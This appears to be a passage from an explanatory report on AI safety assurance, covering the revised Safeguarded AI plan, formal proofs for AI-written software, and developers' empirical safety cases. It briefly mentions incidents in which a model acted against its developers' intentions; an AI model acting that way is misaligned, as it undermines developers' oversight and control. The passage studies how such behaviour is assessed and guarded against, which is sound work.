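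Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, moves £18 million from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof. It says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely than before. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where the programme aims to have AI agents write software together with proofs that it is correct. This has a good precedent in an earlier American programme, where formally verified software components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a crewed helicopter.

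Trained networks are still part of the plan, mainly as controllers for physical systems. The idea is to train a second mathematical object along with the controller. If this object exists, the controller is safe, and checking the object is much easier than finding it. Training it is similar to searching for an invariant. But most of the effort now goes into verifying what AI systems write, and a proof about a program doesn't depend on how the AI that wrote it works.

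These changes give both sides some support. Tegmark and Omohundro predicted in 2023 that AI would transform theorem proving, and the new plan relies on this. Dickson had also expected AI to help with proofs, but much less with models and specifications. Ammann now writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions around them, so people need better ways to examine those. The plan also lists Dickson's question of how an outsider can know that a proof is about the system in front of them. Cryptographic methods may help, but they need further work.

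### What developers rely on now

Safety cases are now part of developers' plans, though mostly as a goal. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include them in their safety frameworks, the documents in which companies set out how they will handle severe risks. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, presents safety cases as a way to carry out the plans in such frameworks.

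In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The paper calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions.

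Official guidance is also shifting towards training. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now appear earlier, while developers are still building a system. The institute doesn't want to impose requirements, but offers to help develop best practice that could later become formal standards. This shift partly meets Feakins and colleagues' objection that AI safety cases begin too late.

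The evidence in all this work is mainly empirical. For example, to show that a model can't do something dangerous, Clymer and colleagues would have a team of testers design tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones. The developer would then train the model to do these tasks and show that it still fails. To show that a model behaves well, developers evaluate it in as many situations as they can. Feakins and colleagues criticise the usual reasoning, saying that developers present a system as safe because they can't find anything wrong with it.

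It is very unlikely that any developer's safety documentation from 2025 or 2026 relies on a formal proof about a frontier model's weights, because the methods for producing one don't exist yet. Even for GPT-2 medium, a far smaller model, Zhang and colleagues could certify only narrow properties around one text at a time.
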